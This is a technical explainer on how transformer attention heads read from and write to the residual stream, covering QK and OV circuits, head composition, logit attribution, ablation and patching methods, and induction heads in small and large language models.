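# How attention heads copy, retrieve and inhibit, and how their outputs combine in the residual stream

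## How attention heads read from and write to the residual stream

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that move information from one position in a text to another. The transformer is the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, and a large one has thousands of heads. Each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of the model's vectors at those positions, multiplies that sum by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. More complicated behaviour arises when heads in later layers use what heads in earlier layers have added.

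Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations a trained network carries out internally. Researchers in the field have traced attention heads that copy a word from earlier in a text, heads that fetch a fact from far back in a long document, and heads that keep other heads from picking a wrong name. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out one task.

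Most of this work rests on a description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied attention-only models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96. They acknowledge that much of the mathematics was already known. Their contribution was to use it to interpret a model's weights.

### From tokens to logits

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Elhage and colleagues' models, the vocabulary had about 50,000 entries. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector, typically 768 numbers long in those models. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position.

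Each layer of a standard transformer then adds to the stream twice. First, the attention heads add information from the current and earlier positions, but not from later ones, because the model's task is to predict what comes next. Then the MLP layer, a small neural network, processes the vector at each position separately and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

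Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth has a short formula. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still write it in the same way:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $x^0$ is the embedding, and each term in the sum is what the attention heads or the MLP layer of layer $k$ added. Because components only add to the stream, what a head writes in layer 2 is still there in layer 20 unless some component in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, perhaps to free up room. Room is scarce because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

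The individual numbers in the residual stream vector have no meaning of their own. Rotating the whole space, with a matching rotation of every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Analysts therefore study these matrices more than the stream itself.

### What one head computes

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. A head has query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$) weight matrices, which are the same for every text. At position $i$, the head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query vector, and multiplies each $x_j$ with $j \le i$ by $W_K$ to get key vectors. The attention score of position $j$ is the dot product of the query with the key at $j$, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1 over $j$. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a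 large weight. The table of all the weights $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern.

The head then multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$, adds up the results with the attention weights, and multiplies the sum by $W_O$. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

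Elhage and colleagues write the whole head as $A \otimes W_{OV}$, where the attention pattern $A$ mixes vectors across positions and the OV matrix $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position in the same way. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$, because the attention score is $x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j$ up to a constant factor.

In a model with 12 heads per layer and a stream of 768 dimensions, both merged matrices measure 768 by 768, but everything passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. A single head can therefore carry only a small part of what a position holds. Two heads can read and write such different parts of the stream that they never interact. (Running a model with the merged matrices would be very wasteful. The rewriting is for analysis only.)

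Textbook accounts hide the fact that heads in a layer simply add. They describe the layer as joining the 12 result vectors $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$ end to end, and multiplying the long vector by one large output matrix. Cut that matrix into 12 blocks of columns, one for each head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\left[\,W_O^{1}, \dots, W_O^{12}\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

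All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so no head affects another in the same layer.

A head thus has two separable parts. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside normalisation, discussed below).

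The separation also explains an odd kind of error. Suppose one head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and so makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Its output depends only on the source token, "keep", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

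A model with no layers only embeds a token and unembeds it. Its logits are $W_U W_E\, t_i$, where $t_i$ represents the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The model can learn only which tokens tend to follow the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Add one layer of heads and multiply out:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij} \left(W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E\right) t_j$$

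This path expansion turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output. With 12 heads there are 13 routes, one through each head and a direct path that takes the token's embedding straight to the logits. The matrix in brackets is the head's token-to-token OV circuit, and each entry gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The QK circuit has a corresponding matrix, $W_E^{T} W_{QK}^{h} W_E$, whose entries are attention scores between pairs of tokens.

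With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table of token pairs has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression or a large database, where every step can be understood but nobody can hold the whole in mind. This comparison slightly overstates how well the model is understood, because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. The weight on "keep" therefore depends on everything else in the text, not only on the score for a single pair of tokens.

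### How heads in different layers combine

A head in the second layer reads a stream that already contains what the first layer wrote. This earlier output can enter the later head through its queries, keys or values.

- **Q-composition**: what the earlier head wrote at the current position changes the later head's query, and so changes what it looks for.
- **K-composition**: what the earlier head wrote at some other position changes the key there, and so changes how much attention that position draws.
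- **V-composition**: what the earlier head wrote at a position becomes part of the value that the later head collects there and moves on.

Multiplying out the attention score shows where the query and key terms come from. If $u_i$ is what the earlier head added at position $i$, then

$$(x_i + u_i)^{T} W_{QK} (x_j + u_j) = x_i^{T} W_{QK} x_j + u_i^{T} W_{QK} x_j + x_i^{T} W_{QK} u_j + u_i^{T} W_{QK} u_j$$

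The term with only $u_i$ is Q-composition, the term with only $u_j$ is K-composition, and the last term uses both. K-composition with a previous-token head makes induction heads possible. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

V-composition behaves differently. Follow information that the first head moves from position $k$ to position $j$, and that the second head then moves from $j$ to $i$:

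$$\sum_{j} A^{2}_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{2} \sum_{k} A^{1}_{jk}\, W_{OV}^{1}\, x_k = \sum_{k} \left(A^{2} A^{1}\right)_{ik} \left(W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\right) x_k$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a single head with attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$, so the pair acts as a virtual head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. In Q- and K-composition, the earlier head's output instead enters the later head's attention scores and passes through the softmax. This changes the pattern $A^2$ in a way that no fixed product of the two heads' matrices can reproduce, so it doesn't create a virtual head.

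Two layers of 12 heads give 24 real heads and 144 virtual ones, one for each pairing of a first-layer head with a second-layer head, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. To test whether virtual heads matter, Elhage and colleagues froze a two-layer model's attention patterns and ran it repeatedly, first replacing every head's output with zero, then with the output saved from the previous run. Each run lets information pass through one more head in succession, so the drop in prediction error from one run to the next measures the contribution of paths through that many heads. Virtual heads contributed little in this model. They suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, but the experiment didn't test this.

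The same paper gives a composition score, which measures from the weights alone how much of what one head writes another is set up to read. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition the transpose of $W_{QK}^2$ takes its place, and for V-composition $W_{OV}^2$ does. If the first head writes only in directions that the second head's matrix ignores, the product is zero and so is the score. Random matrices overlap a little by chance, so the authors subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

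The published diagram of these scores was wrong because a bug multiplied the underlying matrices in the wrong order. As a result, one first-layer head appeared to account for all the composition in the two-layer model. The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with that head, but two of the induction heads also read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. Even when computed correctly, the score shows only that a connection exists in the weights, not that the model uses it on a given text. It also combines all the directions that two heads share, so later researchers have split the matrices into singular vectors to isolate single channels.

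### Contributions to a logit difference

The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each component's output makes its own contribution to each logit. A researcher can measure a head's direct effect on a token's logit from one ordinary run of the model, by taking the dot product of the vector the head wrote at the last position and the token's unembedding vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

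Researchers mostly apply it to the difference between the logit of the right answer and that of a chosen wrong answer. A single logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference also cancels any effect that favours both answers equally, such as that of a head that raises the logits of all city names by the same amount when both answers are cities.

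In an invented example, a model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of", and we measure the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Only three heads contribute to this difference: an early one (E), a middle one (M) and a late one (L).

| Head | Full model | E removed | M removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| M | +2.1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| L | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit difference | +1.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

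In the full model, the contributions add to +1.7. Removing E lowers this total by 1.5, although E's direct effect is only 0.4. M uses E's output to find the word "Colosseum", and without it M attends elsewhere and adds only +0.3. Removing M lowers the total by 1.4, which is less than M's direct effect of 2.1. This is because L lowers the logit of whichever city is ahead, and it lowers the logit of "Rome" by less when "Rome" is no longer far ahead.

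Trained models show both patterns. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing an early attention layer from a 32-layer language model changed the output a great deal, although the layer had almost no direct effect. In the opposite case, called self-repair, later components make up for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed heads one at a time from Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, over a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They define self-repair as the difference between the two, so if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. This difference varied widely between tokens, even for the same head, so no fixed correction factor would make the simple subtraction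 accurate.

### Where the additive picture stops

Outputs add exactly. What does not add is the way each output depends on the others, and three parts of the transformer are responsible.

The softmax inside each head is nonlinear, so when attention patterns are free to change, doubling an earlier head's output does not double its effect on where a later head attends.

Layer normalisation is another. Before each layer reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of this except the division is linear up to a constant, and analysts fold it into the neighbouring weights. They usually treat the divisor as a constant for the text at hand. Rushing and Nanda show what that leaves out. If $S$ is the divisor before a head's removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a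 head in the last layer, with nothing but the final normalisation after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the contributions of the remaining components grow. In an invented example with a logit of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda checked one last-layer head of the smaller Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. They estimate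 that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

The MLP layers are the largest omission. Each applies a non-linear function to its neurons, so its response to two heads together is not the sum of its responses to each. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues concede that less than the remaining third can be understood without them, because many heads exchange information with MLP layers. Newer designs change the components. Barez and colleagues list the grouped attention of Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3 among the current variants. These components still add their results to a residual stream, so the same accounting applies, with the same gaps.

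### Removing and swapping activations

To capture effects that pass through later components, researchers intervene in a run and let the rest of the model recompute.

**Ablation** replaces a component's output and measures what the model loses. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many texts, or its output on another text (resampling). Zero is the crudest choice. A head that always adds roughly the same vector may serve as a constant that later layers depend on, and removing it puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, warns that this fault is inherent in zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. Ablation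 shows that the model depended on the component for these texts and with this replacement, but not what the component contributed, and self-repair can make an important head look minor.

**Activation patching** is more selective, because the researcher chooses what differs between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. They measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat this for every component of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching a component that handles only those shared facts makes no difference. The method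 therefore identifies components that track which landmark it is.

The direction of the patch matters. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activation. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. If a result requires two heads together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either head is enough, as when one serves as a backup for the other, denoising finds both, but noising only one has no effect. Successful denoising also gives little information about earlier steps, because a neuron near the end of the chain carries the results of everything before it, and restoring that neuron alone can restore the answer.

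**Path patching** replaces a head's output along a single connection. A later head's input is a sum, so a researcher can replace one earlier head's term in that sum while leaving that term unchanged everywhere else. This can show whether head A influences the output only through head B, or influences it directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal, which ordinary patching cannot do. Patching the path from a head straight to the logits measures the head's direct effect by intervention. The number of paths grows so fast that researchers test only those they already suspect matter, or estimate the effects from gradients.

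The choice of measure can distort any of these experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead in denoising. The wrong answer has a much higher logit than the right one in the corrupted run, so a patch that merely damages the model lowers that logit and looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

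Every patching result also depends on the prompts used. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country. Finding those components requires a different pair of prompts. Showing that a proposed set of heads suffices for the task requires a separate test, in which the researcher corrupts everything outside the set at once.

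## Copying and induction in small attention-only models

In a one-layer attention-only model, the direct path predicts which token tends to follow the current one, and the heads adjust that prediction based on earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues call the patterns behind these adjustments skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram "A … B C", the head attends from the current token B back to A, and its output at B changes the logit of C as the next token. The QK circuit determines how strongly B attends to A, and the OV circuit determines how attending to A affects the logit of C.

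Some skip-trigrams encode facts about the world. One makes "nes" more likely when the current token is "K" and "Israel" came earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. But most heads use most of their capacity for copying, where the predicted token is the same as the earlier one.

### Copying with one layer

The notes *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* describe one of the paper's examples, in which the earlier token is "perfect". The tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" all attend strongly to it, and "perfect" could plausibly follow any of them. Attending to it raises the logit of "perfect" most, and those of "super", "absolute" and "pure" somewhat less. The head therefore makes an earlier word more likely, but only where such a word would fit. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a primitive form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to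 predict later text better without changing its weights.

A stranger case comes from how tokenizers split words. A tokenizer usually merges a space with the word after it, so " Ralph" is one token. At the start of a paragraph there is no space, and the same name becomes two tokens, "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph", which helps the model complete a name that appeared earlier in the text. This resembles what induction heads do in deeper models, but it depends on a fixed association in the head's weights between these particular tokens, so the head could not complete a name made of arbitrary fragments.

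### The eigenvalue test for copying

To count the copying heads, Elhage and colleagues had to summarize each head's token-to-token OV circuit, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. Each column of $M$ lists one attended token's effect on every logit, and the diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit.

Their summary uses eigenvectors, the vectors $v$ that a matrix $M$ only scales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises its own logits. For example, $v$ might have positive entries for plural nouns and negative ones for singular nouns. Attending to a plural noun would then make other plural nouns more likely and singular nouns less likely.

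A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. A head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is therefore unlikely to have arisen by chance. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model do a significant amount of copying, which agrees with what the authors saw when they inspected the weights. (The test is cheap. Everything a head writes passes through 64 numbers, so a 64-by-64 matrix gives all the non-zero eigenvalues of the 50,000-by-50,000 one.)

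The authors do not treat positive eigenvalues as proof of copying, because the eigenvectors of such a matrix need not be at right angles to one another. An invented vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the problem:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ 4 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive. Attending to the first token raises its own logit by 5, but attending to the second lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 5 − 1 = 4. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average across tokens, but not for every token.

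Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal directly, and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures also suggested copying, but the researchers were not confident that any of them captures it fully. Copying is hard to measure partly because it has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the tokens themselves. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

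### Errors built into a single head

The errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" follow from the split between the QK and OV circuits. Write $a$ for the attended token, $b$ for the current one and $c$ for the next. The head's effect has the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $f_1$ comes from the QK circuit and $f_2$ from the OV circuit. No term depends on $b$ and $c$ together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" puts 0.8 of its attention on "keep" and "at" puts 0.6 there, and that attending fully to "keep" adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay".

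| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| at | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The two correct entries multiply to 2.88, and so do the two wrong ones. The two products are equal for any choice of the four starting numbers, so the head cannot make both correct phrases more likely without also making at least one wrong phrase more likely. Another head or the direct path can offset the error, for instance by lowering the probability of "mind" after "at". Elhage and colleagues think the trade-off probably benefits the model, but they did not measure how much it adds to prediction error.

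A skip-trigram's effect also depends on the rest of the text, because tokens compete for attention. Suppose that "keep" has an attention score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 0. The softmax gives "keep" 95% of the attention. If the text also contains a token with a score of 5, the share of "keep" drops to 12%, and most of the skip-trigram's effect disappears. A list of skip-trigrams therefore shows what a head tends to do, but is not enough to predict its output on a particular text.

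Elhage and colleagues found their examples by searching for the largest entries in the expanded tables, but later work gives a reason for caution about this method. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with an MLP layer and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its weights into about 331 million explicit connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and logits. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the logits raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

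Turner, Wu and Batson attribute such connections to compression. The model's connections all share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so strengthening a useful connection can create a useless one as a side effect. When they removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output, the prediction error rose by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The "utions" connection belongs to the direct path, but a head's OV table passes through an even narrower bottleneck, so its largest entries may include similar accidents. The best check is whether the connection improves predictions on real text.

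### The two-head induction circuit

In the sequence A B C A, the next token is B if the text is repeating itself. To copy B, a head at the final A must attend to position 2. In a one-layer model, its score for that position depends only on the tokens A and B and their positions, and nothing at position 2 records that A came just before. The head can attend there if B tends to follow A in the training data, but not because B followed A in this text.

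A second layer removes the obstacle. By the time its heads compute their keys, a previous-token head in the first layer has written each token's predecessor into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Predecessor written by the previous-token head | Induction head's score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
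| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The previous-token head finds its target by position rather than content. In Elhage and colleagues' models, a head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream plus a vector of sine and cosine values that encodes position, which the models do not store in the stream itself. Moving by one position rotates this vector by a fixed amount. The head's QK circuit can learn that rotation and so give the highest score to the previous position. The OV circuit then writes information about the token at that position.

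At the final A, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A. Its key matrix reads the directions in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position represents the token *before* that position. This is K-composition. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on position $j-1$, the induction head's score for position $j$, up to a constant factor, is

$$s_{ij} = t_i^{T} \left( W_E^{T}\, W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}$$

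The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token just before position $j$. If its diagonal entries are large, the score is high wherever the two tokens match. In the example, only position 2 comes right after A. With a score of 4 there and 0 at the other three positions, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^4/(e^4+3) = 54.6/57.6$, or about 0.95.

The induction head's OV circuit is a copying matrix. Suppose it adds 6 to a token's logit when that token receives all the attention. The head then adds about 5.7 to B's logit, 0.2 to A's (A occurs twice) and 0.1 to C's.

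A score of 4 is enough only because the sequence is so short. In a text that fills the 2,048-token context of Elhage and colleagues' models, if all the other scores were 0, a score of 4 would give the matching position under 3% of the attention. A weight of 0.95 would require a score of about 10.6.

The token B does not affect the matching, because the key that matters holds only the token before it, and A does not affect what the head copies. The circuit can therefore complete a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training. In a real example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the tokenizer splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises its logit.

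If the current token has not occurred before, the head in these models attends to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so the head writes little. A map of attention weights alone would make this token look important, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position.

### Evidence from weights and random tokens

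The composition scores of a two-layer model first suggested this circuit. Most pairs of heads showed no substantial composition. In the exceptions, several second-layer heads read from a single first-layer head through their keys. That first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

The bug in the published diagram of these scores made the circuit look simpler than it was. According to the published correction, the faulty calculation measured how much a later head builds its query from the directions an earlier head writes to. A matching circuit requires this overlap, so the faulty scores highlighted the induction heads and hid other composition, including the connection from the head that attends to the last several tokens.

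Such a connection would allow matches on more than one token, which Elhage and colleagues had already found in other two-layer models. In "X A B … X A", the query at the final A can carry information about the X before it, and the key at B can carry information about the X two places back. A head that also compares these can favor an earlier A that followed X. The paper describes matching on a single previous token as the minimal way to build an induction head.

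Repeated random tokens provide a stronger test of induction than ordinary text. The researchers drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Skip-trigram heads rely on statistics about which tokens usually occur together, and these are useless on such input. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one, although the training data contained nothing like these sequences.

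For the induction circuit to work, both the matching matrix in the QK circuit and the copying matrix in the OV circuit should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive the two sets were, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are positive. They had picked out these heads by their strong K-composition, but they argued that this did not make the result circular, because a composition score measures only size. A large score could equally have gone with negative eigenvalues, which would make a head avoid matching positions. The same argument applies to the faulty scores, which also ignored sign.

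In an ablation with frozen attention patterns, Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little, even in total. When they divided the contribution of paths through a single head by layer, the second-layer heads were more important than the first-layer heads.

This result is compatible with a large role for the previous-token head. The ablation keeps attention patterns fixed, so an induction head still attends to the right position even when the previous-token head writes nothing. The whole benefit is therefore attributed to the induction head. The ablation shows that this model gains little from moving information through two heads in succession, but it doesn't measure how much the second-layer patterns depend on the first layer.

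### How much the simple circuit explains

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses interventions to test how induction heads depend on the first layer, in a different two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing feeds activations from an unrelated text into every part of the computation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should barely get worse.

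The researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They selected passages ending in a type of token for which induction tends to help. The loss on these passages was 0.160, and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text as input. The results below give the percentage of this difference recovered when the heads received only the inputs each hypothesis allows. The researchers restricted the queries, keys and values separately, and then all at once.

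| What the hypothesis allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit: queries and values from token embeddings, keys from the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the outputs of other first-layer heads, with attention weights taken from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
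| Also three first-layer heads treated as if they attended only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The queries were the weakest part of the simple circuit. First-layer heads often attend heavily to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads had presumably adapted to this change, so feeding them the bare embedding removes information they depend on, even though that information contains little about any other token.

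Three of these first-layer heads also attended to earlier copies of the current token. At the first layer, a copy contributes the same token information as the current token, so the last hypothesis could treat the two as equivalent. A looser hypothesis left these three heads and the previous-token head untouched when computing queries and keys, and recovered 91%. It was less specific about what the heads do, and the researchers preferred a more specific hypothesis that recovered nearly as much.

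Most of the gap between 35% and 100% closed when the hypothesis allowed for other first-layer heads and for matches on several tokens, both of which extend the simple circuit. The 35% figure therefore does not mean that an unrelated mechanism carries out the other 65% of induction. The measure is also not a true fraction, since it can fall below 0 or exceed 100%. Some of the researchers who had described induction heads guessed roughly the right figures beforehand. Still, rebuilding these heads from the textbook description alone would lose most of their benefit, even in a two-layer model with no MLPs.

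### A different route to the same behaviour

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how two-layer models can also produce induction through Q-composition. Here, the first-layer head is a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. In A B C A, it attends from position 4 to position 1 and writes the position "1" into the residual stream at position 4. The induction head's query shifts this position by one, so the head attends to position 2, which holds B.

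The previous-token circuit copies A's identity to B's position and then searches for that copy. The duplicate-token circuit finds the earlier A and calculates the position of the token after it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report evidence of this "pointer-arithmetic" in GPT-2 in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, but their own models do not, so heads in those models have no stored position to copy. Elhage and colleagues note that the popular rotary method of encoding position also keeps positional information out of the stream.

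*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found the previous-token version again in a two-layer model with nine heads per layer, trained on a synthetic task that requires finding a match and copying what followed it. At about step 200, the loss dropped as the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads. On sequences of 16 tokens, the first-layer heads attended one place back. In the second half of each sequence, the second-layer heads attended seven places back, which is where the successor lies when the matching token is eight places back. The timing is consistent with a circuit in which neither set of heads is much use without the other, but it does not by itself show that either depends on the other.

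The second-layer head can have the same attention pattern in either circuit, so the pattern alone does not reveal the mechanism. Analysing the weights can reveal it, but this is much harder in large models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

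## Induction heads in large language models

Two-layer models without MLP layers are useful for working out how an induction head operates, but they aren't used in practice to write text, so Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in ordinary transformers. In 2022 they proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Literal repetition is too rare to explain most in-context learning, so the proposal assumes a looser form of the mechanism. A head that completes A B … A with B might also complete A′ B′ … A with B, if A′ resembles A and B′ resembles B in the model's internal representations.

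### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Their 34 models included small ones of one to six layers, some without MLPs, and six full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The evidence is much stronger for the small models.

| Evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
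| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Correlational | All sizes |
| An architecture that makes induction easier changes when both appear | Interventional | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Up to six layers |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | 13 billion parameters |
| The weights show how the heads work | Mechanistic | Small attention-only models |
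| Small and large models give similar measurements | Analogy | Large models |

In every model with more than one layer, the difference in loss jumped early in training from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump. The individual predictions that changed also fit the hypothesis. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" on its later appearances, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

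But something else could have caused both changes. At this point in training, the models may have learned to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that contribute to the same behavior. The researchers also had only about 15 training snapshots for the full-scale models, so two events that happened at different times could easily seem to coincide.

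Their second experiment changed the architecture so that induction no longer needs a previous-token head. The researchers gave each head a trainable number $\alpha$ that blends each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. Access to the previous token is therefore enough to produce the jump, though larger models may use other mechanisms too.

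The strongest results came from ablations, which showed that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. The researchers considered the results only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, because the heads and MLP layers can produce in-context learning jointly. They had no ablations for the full-scale models.

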